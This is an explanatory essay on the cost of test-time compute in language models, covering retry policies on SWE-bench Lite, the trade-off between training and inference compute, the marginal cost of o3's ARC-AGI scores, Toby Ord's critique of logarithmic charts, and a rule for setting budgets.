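The paper simulates both policies with the SWE-bench Lite samples that Brown and colleagues released, leaving out 34 issues with unreliable tests. To solve 5% of the remaining 266 issues, the policy of staying needed 3,340 attempts and Reset-and-Discard needed 95. To solve 25%, they needed 16,165 and 922. Staying therefore took between 17 and 36 times as many attempts. The number of attempts it needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of issues solved, without the worsening returns that the theory predicts. This is probably because the data contain only 250 attempts per issue, which limits how long the simulated policy can stay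 on an unsolved issue.

These savings come from comparison with a weak alternative, since few users would keep trying one problem indefinitely while others wait. A user who allows up to 20 attempts per problem and stops at the first success will spend the same amount and solve the same problems as one who makes 20 rounds of attempts at the unsolved problems. The order of attempts matters if the budget runs out before they are finished. Removing solved issues would save only about half the attempts compared with trying every issue 250 times, according to the curve through DeepSeek's results.

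The advantage of Reset-and-Discard also shrinks when the budget is large enough to solve most problems. On GSM8K, with as many attempts as problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.3% of the problems with Reset-and-Discard and 33.6% with the staying policy. With three times as many attempts, it solved 99.0% and 98.3%. An unreliable checker also narrows the gap, because when it accepts a wrong answer, the staying policy moves on from a problem it would otherwise be stuck on.

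Discarding solved problems makes it easy to combine models. A cheap model can run the first few rounds, and a more expensive one can then try the problems that remain. In the paper's tests on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B with Reset-and-Discard was the cheapest option in dollars. But the larger models used the inferior policy, so the result does not separate the benefit of using a small model from that of Reset-and-Discard.

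### Exchanging training for test-time compute

All these comparisons use models that are already trained, but a developer can also choose how much compute to use for training. Jones (2021) studied the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute in the board game Hex, where a program can use test-time compute to search through possible moves. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed similar trade-offs in several fields. Snell and colleagues point out that much of that survey's analysis of language models assumed that the correct answer was known. Their own comparison uses a learned verifier instead.

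Snell and colleagues compared their PaLM 2 model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens over its lifetime takes about 2NT. Making the model M times larger multiplies both. If the smaller model is to use the same total, it can multiply its compute per question by

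M + 3(D/T)(M − 1).

The amount available to it therefore depends on how heavily people will use the model. The table shows the formula's results for M = 14 and the three levels of use that the researchers considered.

| Tokens generated per training token (T/D) | Compute per question, relative to one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The training compute a model saves is spread over all the questions it answers, so a lightly used model can use much more extra compute on each question than a popular one. With very heavy use, the saving per question becomes negligible and the multiplier falls to M. The multiplier is also M when both models already exist, as in the comparison of the two Llama models.

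The smaller model with extra test-time compute generally did better on easy and intermediate questions, especially under light use. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or under heavy use. The result on the hardest questions fits other evidence about such questions. If a model almost never finds the right approach, 16 times the compute per question is unlikely to help, whereas training can change the model's success rate.

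The trade-off between test-time compute and training compute is specific to this experiment. Snell and colleagues increased only the number of parameters and kept the training data fixed, but dividing the training compute between parameters and data might have produced a stronger large model. The large model also got no extra test-time compute. The small model had to be specially trained to revise its answers, because asking models of that time to correct themselves seldom worked.

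Training and repeated sampling can also reinforce each other. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured coverage on GSM8K for Pythia models whose training compute ranged over about five orders of magnitude. They fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + A / C^α,

where C is training compute and the constants E, A and α depend on k. With one attempt, E was about 2, which implies that further training of this kind would never raise accuracy above e^(−2), or about 14%. With a hundred attempts or more, E was practically zero and the ceiling disappeared. The exponent α also rose, from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. Once E is zero, a tenfold increase in training compute removes about 58% of the remaining negative logarithm of coverage at the higher exponent, compared with 24% of the part above the ceiling at the lower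 one. These are old, small models with no training in long reasoning, and the ceiling is an extrapolation.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with one answer per question, and estimates the FLOPs used for each answer. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched the accuracy of models with more than 30 billion by reasoning at greater length, and still used less compute. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model can write about 16,000 tokens with the compute a 32-billion-parameter model uses for 2,000, ignoring the extra compute needed to handle longer text.

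The best results for a given amount of compute came mostly from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Accuracy rose steeply with the logarithm of compute at first and then levelled off, at a lower amount of compute on GSM8K than on AIME 2025. Almost all the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

The estimates cover what a user pays to run an existing model but leave out what a developer pays to train one. The omission matters because some small reasoning models learn from solutions written by larger models, so their performance depends partly on the larger models' training.

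### The cost of one more solved problem

The average cost per problem can be lower than the cost of solving the last few. At DeepSeek's 2024 price, one attempt at each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite cost $2.16 in total. The table shows how the cost of each additional solved issue rises with more attempts.

| Attempts per issue | Total cost | Issues solved | Cost per additional issue solved |
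|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.16 | 48 | $0.05 |
| 5 | $10.80 | 89 | $0.21 |
| 250 | $540 | 168 | $6.69 |

Even the last figure is an average over the range from 5 to 250 attempts. On the curve through DeepSeek's results, a 251st attempt at every issue would cost about $26 for each additional issue solved, or $12 if the user retried only the unsolved issues. Both figures are still far less than a programmer would charge, so paying for all 250 attempts could be worthwhile if the tests were reliable.

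The same calculation gives a very different answer for OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize tested a preview version in December 2024 on 100 private ARC-AGI puzzles at two settings:

| Samples per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Total cost | Cost per puzzle attempted | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The first 75.7 puzzles cost about $35 each. The next 11.8 cost $453,320, or about $38,400 each. If the score rose linearly with the logarithm of spending, the marginal cost per puzzle at the upper end was about $200,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

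The dollar figures are uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. Ord (2025) notes that ARC Prize raised its estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle within a few months. ARC Prize later lowered the estimate by using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table. These revisions change the dollar cost of an extra puzzle, but not the roughly 170-fold difference in compute between the settings.

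### Ord's argument about logarithmic charts

The philosopher Toby Ord uses o3 as a central example in his essay for Forethought on logarithmic charts. The published chart had a logarithmic horizontal axis, and it showed o3's two scores as neighbouring points on a gently rising line. On a linear axis with the cheaper setting one centimetre from zero, the expensive setting would have been 1.7 metres away.

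Ord argues that charts of this kind encourage people to mistake higher spending for technical progress. Scores rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 within three months, but no test had compared the two models at the same cost. The expensive o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the benchmark's public puzzles. Ord thought o3 was probably better than o1 for a given cost, but he considered the public results only weak evidence of how much better.

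He also regards exponential growth in compute as typical of brute force, though he does not claim that o1 or o3 work that way. In computer science, such growth often marks a problem as intractable. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the decision, which halves the exponent. The compute required still grows exponentially, but the same increase in compute lets the program look twice as many additional moves ahead.

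Ord estimated when o3's best score would become affordable by assuming that, each year, better algorithms would cut the compute required by a factor of three and compute would become 1.4 times cheaper. Costs would then fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. With some allowance for uncertainty, his best guess was that AI would exceed o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years.

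### Falling prices, better models and valuable problems

Costs fell much faster than this forecast implied. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison. ARC Prize described this as a 390-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. At Ord's rate, an improvement that large would have taken more than four years. The $11.64 was still a little over twice what ARC Prize had paid people.

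The size of the improvement depends on which o3 result is the baseline. GPT-5.2 Pro cost only 2.3 times less than the cheaper o3 setting, but scored 15 points more. The rest of the 390-fold difference is the cost gap between o3's two settings, whose scores differed by only 12 points. When scores rise this slowly with cost, a model that scores slightly higher at the same cost can match the old model's best result for a tiny fraction of the money.

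A user who can wait for a newer model may thus avoid paying for the expensive end of the curve, though the new model's returns will also be logarithmic. ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and notes that the curves for reasoning models typically flatten as thinking time increases.

Another reply is that newer models get more from each token. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on some benchmarks, which is the kind of improvement Ord considers substantial. Prucs and colleagues report that efficiency rose from 2023 to 2025, but they measure it by dividing accuracy by the logarithm of compute. At the same accuracy, using 1,000 times as much compute (10¹⁶ operations per question instead of 10¹³) lowers that score by only 19%, so the score mostly reflects accuracy.

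Spending may also rise because the tasks are larger, so *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares an AI system's cost with what a person would charge for the same work. If a model costs $50 to run on a job for which a person would charge $1,000, and its successor costs $500 on a $10,000 job, the cost is ten times higher but still 5% of the human price. By this measure, o3's expensive setting is still poor value, at about 900 times the human cost. An agent that costs hundreds of dollars to do work that would take an engineer weeks may be a bargain.

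*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* accepts that logarithmic returns are a problem for widespread use, but suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The writer is unsure whether such spending thresholds exist. If they do, even $1 million could be a small price for a major scientific result, though not for a puzzle.

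Logarithmic returns give a simple rule for how much to spend. Suppose a solution is worth V dollars and every tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of finding it by g. An extra dollar at a budget of B raises that chance by g/(B ln 10), so spending more is worthwhile until

B = gV / ln 10.

If g is 10 percentage points, roughly the rate on the open conjectures in OEIS Open, the best budget is about 4.3% of the solution's value. That is $4.30 for a problem worth $100 and $43,000 for one worth $1 million. A customer-service company and a pharmaceutical company with the same curve could therefore reasonably choose budgets that differ by a factor of 10,000. The rule holds only while the line stays straight. Once it flattens, even a very valuable problem does not justify a larger budget.
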